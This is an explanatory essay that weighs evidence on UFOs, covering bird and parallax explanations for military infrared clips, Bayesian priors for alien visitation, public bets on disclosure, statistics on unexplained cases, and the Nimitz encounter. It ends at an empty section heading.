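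Using the same method, Haqq-Misra and colleagues also found 27 objects in 12 other PURSUE videos that flickered 2.3 to 11.8 times per second. Seventeen pass the stricter test, and the researchers treat the other ten as candidates. They followed one object for almost two minutes. Its flicker rate varied between 10.0 and 11.2 times per second, and the flickering never paused for more than a second. Birds may therefore explain quite a few of the clips the government has released as unresolved.

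### An island for scale

At the start of PR135 the objects pass a small, low island with a lattice tower and a building. The military has redacted the location, but the scene closely resembles Qaruh Island, off Kuwait. Haqq-Misra and colleagues fitted the camera's view to a map of Qaruh so that they could convert movement across the screen into movement across the sea. If the objects were at sea level, they were travelling at 665 mph, even faster than the crew estimated.

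The alternative is that the objects were slow and much closer to the aircraft, and that most of the apparent speed was parallax. The parallax formula for a motionless object comes from simple geometry. Imagine a straight line from the aircraft, through a motionless object, down to the sea. As the aircraft flies forwards, the line pivots on the object like a seesaw, and its lower end moves backwards across the water. The aircraft's path and the line's path across the water form the bases of two triangles that meet at the object. The triangles have the same shape, so their bases are in the same proportion as their heights. The upper triangle's height is the aircraft's height minus the object's, and the lower one's is the object's height. Therefore:

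ground speed = aircraft speed × object height ÷ (aircraft height − object height)

The crew reported an indicated airspeed of 120 knots. Air is thinner at altitude, so an aircraft with this reading is actually flying at about 83 metres per second when it is 5.8 kilometres up. For an object at 78 per cent of the aircraft's height, the formula gives

83 × 0.78 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 294 metres per second

or about 660 mph, which matches the measured 665 mph to within rounding. To produce the crew's 480 mph at the same airspeed, a motionless object would be at about 72 per cent of the aircraft's height. Birds move, of course, but not fast enough to change the picture much. At 20 metres per second towards the aircraft or away from it, they would need to be at between 73 and 83 per cent of its height to match the measured speed.

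The formula also predicts that the objects will seem to move in the opposite direction to the aircraft, and the crew recorded the aircraft heading north-west and the objects heading south-east. A truly fast object could have been going in any direction, so this match is modest evidence for parallax. The simultaneous changes of direction may be false manoeuvres caused by tracking, because the camera followed the group for most of the clip and any turn of the camera would have shifted all six objects together.

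This geometry shows that the apparent speed doesn't require six fast objects near the sea, but it doesn't rule them out. The case for birds rests mainly on the flicker, along with a further test that depends on temperature.

### Colder than the sea

The six objects appear bright, but infrared displays can show hot things as either white or black. The first version of the paper, in October 2026, treated white as hot and described the objects as warm. The November version reverses this because of the tower on the island. On the night of the sighting, the air there was about 38°C and the sea about 33°C, so a painted tower should have been warmer than the sea, but it looks darker. The display was therefore showing hot things as black, and the bright objects were colder than the water behind them.

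If the tower had looked bright, the objects would have been hotter than the sea, which would be hard to explain if they were birds. The island's scale puts them at an altitude of about 4.6 kilometres, where the air would be roughly 30 degrees colder than at the surface. Feathers insulate a bird's body, so its outer surface at that height should be much colder than a sea at 33°C.

It also counts against the fast alternative, because friction and compression in the air would heat an ordinary solid object flying at 665 mph near the sea by about 40 degrees, so it should have looked hotter than the water. Polished metal is an exception, because it reflects the cold night sky and can look colder than it is. The paint on the tower matters for the same reason, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues know about it from a single published description. They also had to estimate the air temperature from a weather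 model and a station on the coast, because nobody measured it at the island.

Balloons at 4.6 kilometres would also have passed the temperature test. The first version of the paper had found birds a good explanation even while taking the objects to be warm. The altitude was still undetermined then, and a warm bird nearer the sea would not have been surprising. The test became demanding only after the altitude had been worked out from the island.

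### The altitude problem

That altitude is the main difficulty for the bird explanation. Birds migrating at night mostly fly in the lowest few kilometres, and radar in southern Israel has detected autumn migrants mainly below 1.5 kilometres. But herons and gulls can cruise at 4.5 kilometres or more, and some songbirds climb above 6 kilometres when their night flights continue into the day. A flock at 4.6 kilometres would be unusual but well within birds' abilities.

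The local birds do not fit very well. Several thousand terns nest on Qaruh and two nearby islands from May to July, but the two kinds of tern in the comparison data flap only 3.3 and 4.5 times per second. Birds flap faster in thin air, but even if the faster tern's rate rose by 0.4 flaps per second for each kilometre of height, as it does for birds that alternate flapping and gliding, it would reach only about 6.3 flaps per second at this altitude.

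A wing can brighten the image twice in each beat, so at first it seemed possible that the objects were flapping at half the measured rate, like terns. The November version gives evidence against this. The objects also wobble slightly in position at the full rate of 7.1 to 7.9 times per second, with nothing above the noise at half that rate. In the Las Vegas recordings, an animal whose image brightened twice per wingbeat wobbled mainly at the wingbeat rate. Ducks, grebes and waders such as plovers and godwits are therefore better candidates than terns.

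The crew's estimate that the objects were at 22,000 feet (6.7 kilometres) conflicts with the reconstruction from the island. If the objects were at 4.6 kilometres and at 78 per cent of the aircraft's height, the aircraft was at about 5.9 kilometres. The crew's figure would then put the objects above the aircraft, but they appear against the sea, so they must have been below it. Either the crew's figure or the reconstruction is wrong. The crew had no range, so their altitude estimate is as uncertain as their speed estimate, but they presumably knew their own altitude.

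The Air Force could help settle this by releasing the aircraft's altitude. An altitude near 5.9 kilometres would support the reconstruction. If the aircraft was at 10 kilometres and the 665 mph measurement is still right, motionless objects would have to be at about 7.4 kilometres, higher than nearly all birds fly.

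## How probable the claim is before the evidence, and what the bets show

A flock of birds at 7.4 kilometres would be very unusual, but most people would still find it more believable than six alien craft, because everyone knows that birds exist and nobody has confirmed an alien visit. This judgement depends on their priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. Informed people's priors for alien visitation run from about 1 in 100 to far below 1 in 10,000.

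### Building a prior

There are no confirmed alien visits to count, so people who try to estimate the prior probability of the claim break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the results.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did this in 2021. His scenario starts with panspermia, the idea that life can travel between planets or stars inside rocks. He supposes that:

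1. life spread in this way among the stars that formed together with the Sun;
2. at one of those stars it produced a long-lived advanced civilisation, long before there were humans;
3. that civilisation stopped itself from spreading across the galaxy, and came here to stop others from doing so;
4. while it waits, it allows people glimpses of its craft but no clear contact.

Hanson gives each step a probability of at least 10 per cent, which makes the whole scenario at least 1 in 10,000. He has since put the prior at roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

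Hanson's scenario is elaborate because it has to explain why astronomers have seen no signs of alien civilisations. They probably should have seen some by now if civilisations able to reach the Earth were common throughout the universe. Hanson proposes that life may be rare in general but common around stars that formed with the Sun, and that our neighbours choose not to build anything we could see.

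The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2023) reaches a higher figure, 1 per cent, in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* He multiplies a 10 per cent chance that at least one civilisation exists that could have reached us by now by a 10 per cent chance that such a civilisation has a presence around the Earth. His main reason for the second estimate is that a young civilisation would be well worth studying. As a check, he asks how likely humans would be to keep probes around other living planets if they could, and 10 per cent seems sensible to him.

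Vinding's 1 per cent isn't directly comparable with Hanson's figure, which already includes the chance that visitors would behave like UFOs. Vinding gives a 30 per cent chance that visitors would be visible only occasionally. Multiplying his two figures gives 0.3 per cent, which is 3 to 30 times Hanson's estimate.

Much larger disagreements can easily arise, because nobody has measured the probability of any of Hanson's four steps. If each had a probability of 30 per cent, the product would be about 1 in 120. At 3 per cent each, it would be about 1 in 1.2 million. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten at every step therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 in the product.

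More astronomy helps less than one might expect. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, William Lane (2025) cites an estimate that our galaxy could hold about 3 million technological civilisations. The estimate assumes that life on a suitable planet develops technology within 5 billion years. Lane argues that biologists no longer have good evidence of any step so improbable that it would stop life on nearly every planet from getting that far. This may be true, but biologists have only one planet to study, and humans could only have evolved on a planet where every step succeeded.

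Such deep uncertainty is a reason to avoid a tiny prior, though it is sometimes treated as a reason to use one. Suppose someone thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Their overall probability is the average of the two, about 1 in 200. To hold a prior of 1 in a billion, a person has to be nearly certain that every argument for a higher figure fails. Vinding accepts that priors a few orders of magnitude below his own are defensible, but he rejects a prior so low that it practically rules out visitors.

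### Would visitors let themselves be seen?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a case against alien UFOs that concerns Hanson's fourth step and doesn't depend on aliens being rare. He argues that anything able to cross interstellar space should be far more intelligent and technologically advanced than humans. Known physics allows surveillance robots the size of bacteria, so visitors would not need large craft to watch us. If they wanted to hide, they would succeed, and if they wanted to help, people would not still be dying of cancer. Visitors who wanted neither would have taken the solar system apart for its matter and energy. Yudkowsky thinks very few goals would lead them to hide most of the time but occasionally fly about in large visible vehicles.

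Vinding replies that Yudkowsky's three options leave out visitors who prefer to hide but make exceptions. They might show themselves to test our reactions, as biologists do with animals, or to get us used to them slowly. They might interfere with nuclear weapons because a war would ruin what they came to study. Vinding also doubts that anyone can rule out advantages to a larger craft, which might carry more computing power or manoeuvre better. Lane adds that spies make mistakes, and that testing an opponent's defences can require attracting attention.

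Yudkowsky's point about size works well against craft sent only to watch, but it is weak against craft that are meant to be seen. Still, ignorance of alien motives doesn't obviously favour Vinding. Hanson defends his 10 per cent by saying that we often fail to explain the behaviour of human societies, so we shouldn't be confident about an alien one. But if visitors could behave in thousands of ways and we know nothing about their goals, any particular pattern should get a small share of the probability, and staying for decades at the edge of visibility is a rather particular pattern. Listing motives that would produce it shows only that it is possible, which isn't enough to justify giving it a tenth of the total.

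Vinding's other reply is that we should consider only visitors whose behaviour is compatible with our existence. Perhaps most aliens who reached a planet like ours would strip it for resources, but if they had done that here, nobody would be around to discuss UFOs. Quiet, occasionally visible aliens make up a much larger share of the remaining visitors than of all possible visitors.

This is correct, but it changes less than it seems to. Suppose the Earth has 10,000 equally probable histories, and visitors arrive in 1,000 of them. In 990 they destroy the conditions for human life, in 9 they hide perfectly, and in 1 they mostly hide but are sometimes seen. Occasionally visible visitors are 1 in 1,000 of all visitors, but 1 in 10 of those compatible with our existence. However, the probability that such visitors are here rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,010, because discarding the 990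 histories makes visitors of any kind much less probable. Vinding therefore still needs a separate reason to expect visitors who leave a planet alone. His reason is the value of studying us, and much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much weight that motive deserves.

In a comment at Econlib (2021), Scott Sumner, another economist, put the odds that intelligent life is visiting the Earth at 1 in 100, and the odds that the UFOs people observe are its spacecraft at 1 in 1,000.

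### Could mistakes explain the best reports?

Hanson's case rests on reported sightings as well as his prior. He counts more than 100,000 since 1940 and guesses that at least a thousand are both dramatic and hard to explain. He considers four explanations: error, hoaxes, secret human groups, and secret groups from beyond the Earth. He thinks errors on that scale would have to be close to gross incompetence, and hoaxes would take a huge conspiracy lasting decades. He therefore gives substantial weight to the two kinds of secret group.

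David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson dismisses error as an explanation for UFO reports without giving an argument. Hanson tells readers who still disagree after looking at the cases to pay more attention. Thorstad asks what makes UFO reports different from reports of ghosts, witches and Bigfoot, which are usually explained by error. Hanson had said only that the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies looked much worse to him.

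Hanson has since given a better answer, that ghosts and telepathy conflict with established science while alien craft do not. But this doesn't deal with Bigfoot, a large ape that would break no law of nature. Thorstad doesn't address Hanson's calculation of the prior, but his criticism of the likelihood ratio succeeds. If a hundred thousand people report something odd in the sky, a thousand very impressive mistakes may be normal. Hanson's argument needs an estimate of how many such mistakes to expect, which he doesn't give.

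Vinding's numbers are sensitive to the same problem. He starts with a 1 per cent probability that visitors are here, then calculates one posterior for a world with no truly unusual UFOs and another for a world with occasional sightings of them. In the first, he puts the probability of seeing nothing unusual at 10 per cent if visitors are here and 98 per cent if they are not, which lowers the 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In the second, he puts the probability of occasional sightings at 30 per cent with visitors and 1.5 per cent without. That likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17 per cent.

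Vinding thinks our world is more like the second, largely because of the 2004 Nimitz encounter. But "truly unusual" is a conclusion about the objects. Everyone agrees only that people have reported unusual objects. Such reports would be very probable whether or not anyone is visiting, so the ratio for that evidence is much nearer to 1 than to 20.

Most of this disagreement has little to do with the number of habitable planets. Somebody could treat Hanson's first three steps as certain and still end up with a prior of one in a million, by giving the fourth step that probability. Somebody else could accept Vinding's 1 per cent and still believe that no UFO report so far has been evidence for the claim.

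### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Thorstad bases his criticism on this maxim, which sceptics often use against UFO claims. In odds form, a hypothesis reaches even odds when the likelihood ratio equals the prior odds against it. The ratio needed is 99 with Vinding's prior of 1 in 100, and 9,999 with a prior of 1 in 10,000. Reaching 95 per cent from the lower prior takes a ratio 19 times as large, or about 190,000.

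Evidence is "extraordinary" in this calculation if it would hardly ever turn up without aliens, whether or not it is spectacular. Its probability can't exceed 100 per cent if the hypothesis is true, so a ratio of 9,999 requires a probability of no more than 1 in 9,999 if the hypothesis is false. A blurred clip fails this test, however strange it looks, because military cameras would record blurred objects anyway. A fragment of metal whose isotopes matched nothing in the solar system might pass, if several laboratories confirmed the result.

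The idea is much older than the wording. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should proportion belief to evidence, and that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put numbers on a similar idea in his 1814 essay on probability. He imagined a witness who is right nine times out of ten. The witness sees a ball drawn from an urn holding 999 black balls and one white, and reports that it was white. In 10,000 draws, the ball would be white 10 times, and the witness would say so 9 times. It would be black 9,990 times, and the witness would wrongly call it white 999 times. So only 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball, less than 1 per cent, would be true.

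Laplace also explained why we often believe reports of improbable events. If the same witness says that someone drew ticket number 79 out of 1,000, we should believe it with 90 per cent confidence. Drawing that ticket is as improbable as drawing the white ball, but a mistaken witness was equally likely to name any of 998 other wrong numbers, so few mistakes produce the report "79". In the urn case, every mistake about a black ball produces the same false report, that the ball was white. UFO sightings resemble the urn case because people can mistake birds, balloons, planets and camera faults for a craft that moves impossibly.

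The astronomer Carl Sagan made the modern wording famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, when discussing alien visits. Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society still uses it. In Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?*, he says that the biggest discovery in history can't rest only on eyewitnesses, grainy videos and blurry photographs.

Lane objects that the maxim doesn't apply here. He follows the astrobiologist Sean McMahon, who would call a claim extraordinary only if we can independently judge it to be highly improbable or contrary to well-supported science. The arrival of an alien craft would not overturn any scientific theory, and Lane thinks it seems improbable only because people assume they know how aliens would behave. But a claim can be consistent with all of science and still be very improbable, such as the claim that there is a snow leopard in Hyde Park. Lane concludes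 only that scientists should consider the hypothesis alongside others when the evidence in a case warrants it, and a low prior is no objection to that.

He also complains that sceptics stretch highly improbable ordinary explanations to fit a case and never consider an alien one. The complaint is fair against anyone who doesn't compare the two. An ordinary explanation with a prior of 1 in 1,000 starts out 1,000 times more probable than an extraordinary one at 1 in a million, but it can end up less probable if it fits the details badly enough.

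Hanson raises a different objection, that ordinary evidence often overcomes very low priors. He estimates that about 1 death in 1,000 is a murder and that about 1,000 associates could have committed it. The prior that a particular person murdered a particular victim is therefore about one in a million, yet juries convict on evidence he considers not much better than that in the best UFO cases. But the UFO cases have nothing equivalent to the body in a murder case. A body with a knife in its back makes murder nearly certain before anyone identifies a suspect, which raises the probability that a particular associate is guilty from about one in a million to about one in 1,000.

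### Bets as stated priors

People risk no money by stating a careless prior unless they bet on it, when they can lose a lot. In June 2023 a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, offered to pay sceptics a small sum immediately in return for a promise to pay a large one if they lost the bet. They would lose if, within five years, the forum's members came to think it more likely than not that at least one UFO case had an explanation beyond the accepted picture of the world, such as aliens, time travel or the supernatural. Several people accepted odds of 50 to 1. After paying nine of them a total of $4,864, the user asked for at least 150 to 1.

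That July, Yudkowsky put up $150,000 against $1,000. He would receive the $1,000 at once and have to pay $150,000 with some probability *p*. He breaks even when

1,000 = *p* × 150,000, so *p* = 1/150, or about 0.7 per cent

If he was betting to make money, he thought his chance of having to pay was lower than that. The bet gives only an upper limit on his estimate, because someone who thought the chance was one in a billion would also have accepted. By the same reasoning, the user who paid him must have thought the chance of winning was above 0.7 per cent.

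Both limits apply to the chance of a payout, not to the chance that aliens are here. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that aliens are visiting, and a 5 per cent chance that, if they are, proof will persuade the forum in time. Ignoring false alarms, this person would have a 0.5 per cent chance of having to pay on Yudkowsky's side of the bet, so they should take that side.

False alarms matter because the bet depends on whether belief passes 50 per cent, not on whether the claim is true. If a person's probabilities are well calibrated, 5 in every 1,000 claims they rate at 0.5 per cent are true. More than half of the claims that at some point rise above 50 per cent in their estimation must also be true, so fewer than 10 of the 1,000 can do so. For any one such claim, this person should therefore expect less than a 1 per cent chance of ever passing 50 per cent.

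A sceptic who gives the claim a probability of 0.5 per cent could therefore have almost a 1 per cent chance of having to pay, and at odds of 150 to 1 could lose money on average. The bet is sure to favour them, whatever the pattern of false alarms, only if their probability is below about 0.33 per cent. By the same argument, anyone who says that aliens are very improbable but expects to be convinced soon should already have raised their probability.

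### Deadlines, debts and judges

A sceptic can never win outright a bet that has no deadline, but a short deadline tests whether disclosure is near more than whether visitors exist. In November 2024 another LessWrong user paid $1,000 against $50,000 in a similar bet that runs until 2029. The taker first tried to talk the user out of it, pointing out that someone who had repeatedly made five-year bets on proof of visitors since the Roswell story of 1947 would have lost 15 times in a row. That record is strong evidence against visitors we would have found by now, but much weaker evidence against visitors who are good at hiding.

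The believer pays in advance and so carries all the credit risk. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the sceptic will not pay, the believer's break-even probability at 150 to 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.83 per cent. The sceptic can also invest the money in the meantime. At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 becomes $1,276 in five years, which raises the sceptic's break-even probability to 0.85 per cent. Most people can't afford to lose $150,000, so refusing the bet doesn't show that they believe in aliens.

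Hanson and his friend Bryan Caplan, also an economist, avoided some of these problems in a bet announced at Econlib in 2021. Hanson paid $10. Caplan owes him $10,000, growing by 5 per cent a year, if he ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited the Earth during their lifetimes. The growth roughly compensates Hanson for paying early, so the break-even probability stays near 0.1 per cent. The bet ends when either man dies. Caplan is the only judge, which works because Hanson trusts him, but it means Hanson is betting on whether Caplan will be convinced as well as on whether aliens have visited. The $10 stake is also too small to show much about what Hanson believes.

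Shermer and Avi Loeb agreed to let institutions decide their bet. According to Skeptic, the American magazine that Shermer publishes, Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence by 31 December 2030. Neither man can easily influence these institutions, but they could take years to agree about genuine evidence. Loeb could also win without any UFO report being right, because an interstellar object that turned out to be alien technology would count. His argument for his side is mostly about searching for such objects.

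The stakes are almost no evidence of either man's prior. The total is $1,000, and the space journalist Leonard David notes that it goes to the Galileo Project Foundation whoever wins. Loeb directs the Galileo Project. Neither man can make a profit, so the bet has no break-even probability, and both mainly risk their reputations. One of Loeb's stated reasons for betting is that it is better to be an optimist. The bet is on Long Bets, a site for long-range public wagers, which Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, judged to be "dysfunctional and poorly-structured" as a prediction market.

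Prediction markets have more money in them, but their traders are betting on a different question. Kalshi reported a 16 per cent chance of official US confirmation of extraterrestrial life during 2026, after a podcast remark by Barack Obama that he soon walked back. It explained that traders were predicting the government's behaviour. Polymarket's *US Confirms That Aliens Exist?* contract for the end of June 2026 settled as "No", and the one for the end of December later stood at 7 per cent. A definite statement by any federal agency that extraterrestrial life exists would settle it as "Yes", even if NASA had only found a microbe on Mars.

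The PURSUE releases don't appear to have led any of these bettors to concede. In October 2026, after five months of releases, IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed* (2026) said Shermer's bet still stood on the same terms. Shermer has joined the UAP Science Advisory Council that Loeb leads. Critics quoted in IBTimes UK's *UFO Skeptic Made $1,000 Standing Bet That Disclosure Will Never Happen* see a conflict of interest, although he has no money to gain, and Loeb has publicly bet on the opposite outcome.

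The odds on LessWrong changed earlier. By September 2023, one sceptic who had offered 110 to 1 would offer new bettors only 20 to 1, though the existing bets stood. Yudkowsky's bet still has more than a year to run. It covers only UFOs spotted before 19 July 2023, which includes GoFast but excludes the six objects filmed off Kuwait in 2025, even if they turned out to be alien craft.

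## What an unexplained case is evidence for, and why it can divide reasonable people

People who believe in alien visitors often cite the reports that investigators have looked into and failed to explain. How strongly these reports support that belief depends on why they remain unexplained.

Suppose a Navy crew films two foil party balloons. One passes close to the jet, and a single frame shows its string, so an analyst recognises it and closes the case. The other is far away and covers only five pixels, so it stays in the files as unidentified. An alien craft filmed at that distance would have stayed there too. Because investigators remove the clear recordings of ordinary things, most of the remaining cases have poor data, whether or not alien craft exist.

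### How many cases investigators explain

AARO resolved 114 of the 319 new reports in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*. It moved 191 to an archive for cases with too little data to tell whether the object did anything unusual, and selected nine for further analysis by scientific and intelligence specialists.

GEIPAN, the French space agency's UAP group, has collected reports for more than 40 years. It sorts them into identified, probably identified, unidentified for lack of data, and unidentified after investigation. GEIPAN's *Distribution of Observation Cases by Type, Dynamic Statistics* gives each category's share of 3,188 cases as of February 2025.

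Allan Hendry, a commercial artist, investigated 1,307 reports in 15 months for the Center for UFO Studies, a private American group, and published the results in 1979. According to *UFO Handbook* (2010), a review of his book, he identified 1,158 of the reports and left 113 unidentified.

| | Reports | Identified | Unexplained after investigation, or sent for further analysis | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
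| AARO, year to May 2025 | 319 | 36% | 3% | 61% |
| GEIPAN, all years | 3,188 | 65% | 3% | 31% |
| Hendry, 1976–77 | 1,307 | 89% | 9% | 3% |

The three identification rates aren't directly comparable. Hendry could telephone his witnesses, for example, while AARO often has only a short file from a military unit. But at both AARO and GEIPAN, lack of data accounts for more than nine tenths of the cases without an identification.

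The rates also depend on the investigators' tools. In the same period, AARO resolved another 256 cases from earlier years, largely because it had acquired software that models where satellites are and when they reflect sunlight. Analysts used it to attribute 238 old and new reports to satellite flares. Many of these reports had been unexplained until AARO had the software. AARO's *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) records that a year earlier the office had received 757 reports and resolved only 118.

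GEIPAN has had a similar experience re-examining its old unexplained cases. Its list of re-examined cases has 155 entries, some of them parts of a single earlier case. GEIPAN now considers 103 explained or probably explained, including 23 attributed to the Moon or Venus. Another 48 are unusable, mostly for lack of information, and four are still unexplained.

A sceptic shouldn't conclude that 97 per cent of GEIPAN's other unexplained cases would also be explained. GEIPAN probably did not choose the cases at random, and some of its explanations are weak. *A classification methodology consolidated over decades* defines a case's strangeness as 1 minus the probability of the best known explanation, and GEIPAN accepts an explanation when the score is below 0.5. It attributes a sighting at Estaing in July 1989 to a foil balloon with a strangeness of 0.45, so by its own estimate there is a 45 per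 cent chance that the object was something else. Three of the four cases that remain unexplained have the highest scores on the list for the amount and reliability of their information, although this is partly because GEIPAN requires good information before it will call a strange case unexplained.

Hendry wanted there to be UFOs that defied the laws of physics, but he wondered whether his 113 unexplained cases were ordinary objects misperceived "to the point of fantasy". Klass (1980), a well-known critic of UFO claims, notes in his review of Hendry's *The UFO Handbook* that Hendry rated only 20 of the 113 as having a minimal chance of an ordinary explanation. Fourteen of those were lights in the night sky. Klass also calculates that Hendry had less than three hours for the average case, whereas GEIPAN has occasionally needed up to 250 hours for a case.

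### The likelihood ratio for "some cases remain unexplained"

AARO held 1,870 reports at the end of May 2025. Suppose that all of them had ordinary causes and that its analysts had a 99 per cent chance of identifying each one, which is far better than they manage. The probability that they would identify every case is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,870 times, or about 1 in 145 million. Some cases would almost certainly remain unexplained without any alien craft. They would almost certainly remain with alien craft too, so the likelihood ratio is

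P(some unexplained, if the extraordinary hypothesis is true) ÷ P(some unexplained, if it is false) ≈ 1 ÷ 1 = 1

The mere existence of unexplained cases is therefore ambiguous evidence in the strict sense, and it should not change anyone's odds.

A statistic that sceptics often cite has much the same weakness. AARO has found an ordinary cause in every case it resolved, but resolving a case usually means finding a known cause for it. Unless the evidence was overwhelming, AARO would have archived a sighting of an alien craft as unresolved, along with sightings of balloons too distant to identify. The statistic is therefore only slight evidence against alien craft.

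The number of cases left unexplained can be more informative, provided the data are good. Suppose analysts can identify half of all ordinary objects in poor recordings and 99 per cent of them in clear ones. From 1,000 poor recordings, they would leave 500 unexplained if every object was ordinary and 510 if 20 were alien craft, a difference nobody could detect in practice. From 1,000 clear recordings, they would leave 10 unexplained if every object was ordinary and about 30 if 20 were alien craft. An analyst who knew how often clear recordings of ordinary objects go unidentified could learn a lot from the extra 20.

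Nobody knows that rate for military video. GEIPAN comes closest to the right comparison because it grades the quality of the information separately from the strangeness of the sighting. In February 2025, unexplained cases with medium-quality information made up 1 per cent of its cases, and there were no unexplained cases with high-quality information. Another 2.2 per cent were unexplained but had no such grade. This is some evidence against extraordinary craft over France, but GEIPAN works mainly from witnesses' accounts, and it may rarely give these the top grade, whatever the witness saw.

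### Whether unexplained cases are different

*Survey and analysis of French UAP* (2014) summarises a statistical study which found that unexplained reports differed from explained ones. Unexplained reports came disproportionately from thinly populated districts and from the hours between 9 pm and 3 am. Of the reports that placed the object close to the witness, 72 per cent were unexplained. If the unexplained cases were only ordinary sightings with a few details missing, one might expect them to resemble the explained cases in other respects.

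The hours and places fit the poor-data explanation quite well, since there is less light late at night and fewer other witnesses in the countryside. Closeness is harder to account for, because a nearby object should be easier to recognise. Hendry's cases show the same pattern. He found ordinary explanations for at least 93 per cent of lights in the night sky, but only about 80 per cent of objects that witnesses placed within 500 feet.

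However, the distance in such a report is the witness's own estimate. One woman told Hendry that on several nights she had seen a UFO close enough to make out the silver-coloured faces of its occupants. Her husband thought it looked like a star, and Hendry concluded that it was Venus. A mistake like hers makes the object seem close and the story harder to match to a planet. Misperception alone could therefore produce the link between closeness and strangeness, though real craft landing near people would produce it too.

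Xavier Passot, who led GEIPAN from 2011 to 2015, treats witnesses as measuring instruments that have errors. In *The UFO Testimony Reliability from 2000 GEIPAN Reports*, he compares the unexplained cases to outliers, measurements that lie far from all the others. An outlier may be a discovery or a mistake. A physicist can often find out which by measuring again, but a UFO investigator usually can't repeat the observation.

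### The Nimitz encounter

A believer can accept all of this and reply that a few unexplained cases involve trained witnesses and several sensors. The best-known is the Nimitz encounter of November 2004, off southern California. Two F/A-18F jets from the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz were on a training flight when a controller aboard the cruiser USS Princeton sent them to look for an object on the cruiser's radar. The four crew members saw a patch of churning water and, above it, a white, wingless object shaped like a Tic Tac mint.

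Commander David Fravor, flying the lead jet, descended towards the object. *David Fravor Statement for House Oversight Committee* (Fravor, 2023) puts his jet at about 15,000 feet and the object at 12,000. When he was about half a mile away, the object "rapidly accelerated and disappeared". The crew of the other jet, about 8,000 feet above him, also lost sight of it. The controller then told them it had reappeared on the Princeton's radar at their rendezvous point, about 60 miles away.

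| Witness or sensor | What it reportedly detected | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fravor and his weapons officer | An object that moved abruptly, responded to the jet and vanished | Testimony |
| Alex Dietrich, the other pilot, and her weapons officer | The object, from higher up, until it vanished | Testimony |
| The Princeton's radar | Similar objects over about two weeks, then one at the rendezvous point | Accounts by Fravor and members of the ship's crew |
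| Radar on the Nimitz and an E-2 surveillance aircraft | The object | Fravor's testimony, as in SAN's *History made during House hearing on UFOs, UAPs* |
| Infrared camera on a later flight | A small, blurred shape | The FLIR video |

Only the last row lists a recording the public can examine, and that recording shows none of the manoeuvres Fravor described. Chad Underwood filmed it after Fravor had landed, and did not see the object with his own eyes. The shape stays near the centre of the picture until the end, when it slides off to the left, which could happen because the camera stopped tracking it. Nothing in the video establishes that this was the object Fravor had seen.

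The most striking speed in the case also depends on assuming that the object that vanished was the one that then appeared on radar. An object that covers 60 miles in less than a minute is travelling at more than 3,600 mph. But the controller's message shows only that there was a radar contact at the rendezvous point soon after the object vanished. If the Princeton had been detecting several objects for two weeks, this could have been a different one, and there would be no speed to calculate. A continuous radar track between the two places would rule that out, but Fravor does not mention one.

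The visual sighting is stronger evidence. Fravor saw the object in daylight from a changing angle, while two other people watched from a different position. A reflection in one canopy, or a balloon drifting close to one jet, would not have looked the same to both crews, so a simple visual mistake is much less likely. We can infer little from the sighting about the object's size or acceleration, because nobody recorded the directions in which the crews were looking. Pilots can also misjudge distances badly. AARO found that civilian pilots tended to put unidentified lights at 45,000 to 60,000 feet, when many of them were satellites hundreds of kilometres up.

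### How independent the reports are

Several sources strengthen a case most when their possible errors are independent. Hendry investigated a sighting in which six people watched a bright light through a telescope and then rang a naval air station, where the radar operator searched and found a weak, unidentified blip. Hendry concluded that the light was a star and that unusual atmospheric conditions had caused the blip that seemed to confirm the sighting. The operator had found the blip because the callers' request prompted a search. Klass claimed more generally that a radar operator asked to look for an unknown target will almost always find one.

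Off California, by contrast, the radar contact came first and sent the pilots to a particular area to look for something odd. The controller who reported the contact at the rendezvous point knew that the jets had been chasing an object, and Underwood went looking because Fravor had told him to keep an eye out. The two crews could hear each other on the radio during the encounter and talked about it afterwards. The reports therefore have some common causes, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of reports from people who knew nothing of one another, though it doesn't mean that anyone invented anything.

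Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, without any extraordinary craft, the pilots, the radar and the infrared camera each have a 1 in 20 chance of reporting an apparent anomaly, and that a real craft would certainly produce all three reports. If the sources are independent, the probability of three false reports is

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

so the likelihood ratio is 8,000. If instead one false report gives each of the others an even chance of going wrong as well, the probability is

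1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/80

and the ratio is only 80. Starting from Hanson's lower prior of 1 in 10,000, independent reports would raise the probability of an extraordinary craft to 44 per cent, and connected ones to 0.8 per cent.

Selection matters here too, because people discuss Nimitz for being among the best of many thousands of cases. A coincidence with a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening in any one naval exercise has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in 8,000 exercises. Somebody who then picks out that exercise will have a very impressive case.

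The Nimitz case is still much better evidence than a sighting of a distant light. It probably supports the extraordinary hypothesis to some extent, although it also supports secret human technology. The strength of that support depends mostly on how often trained crews and their instruments are wrong at the same time, which nobody has measured.

### Jaynes and the telepathy experiment

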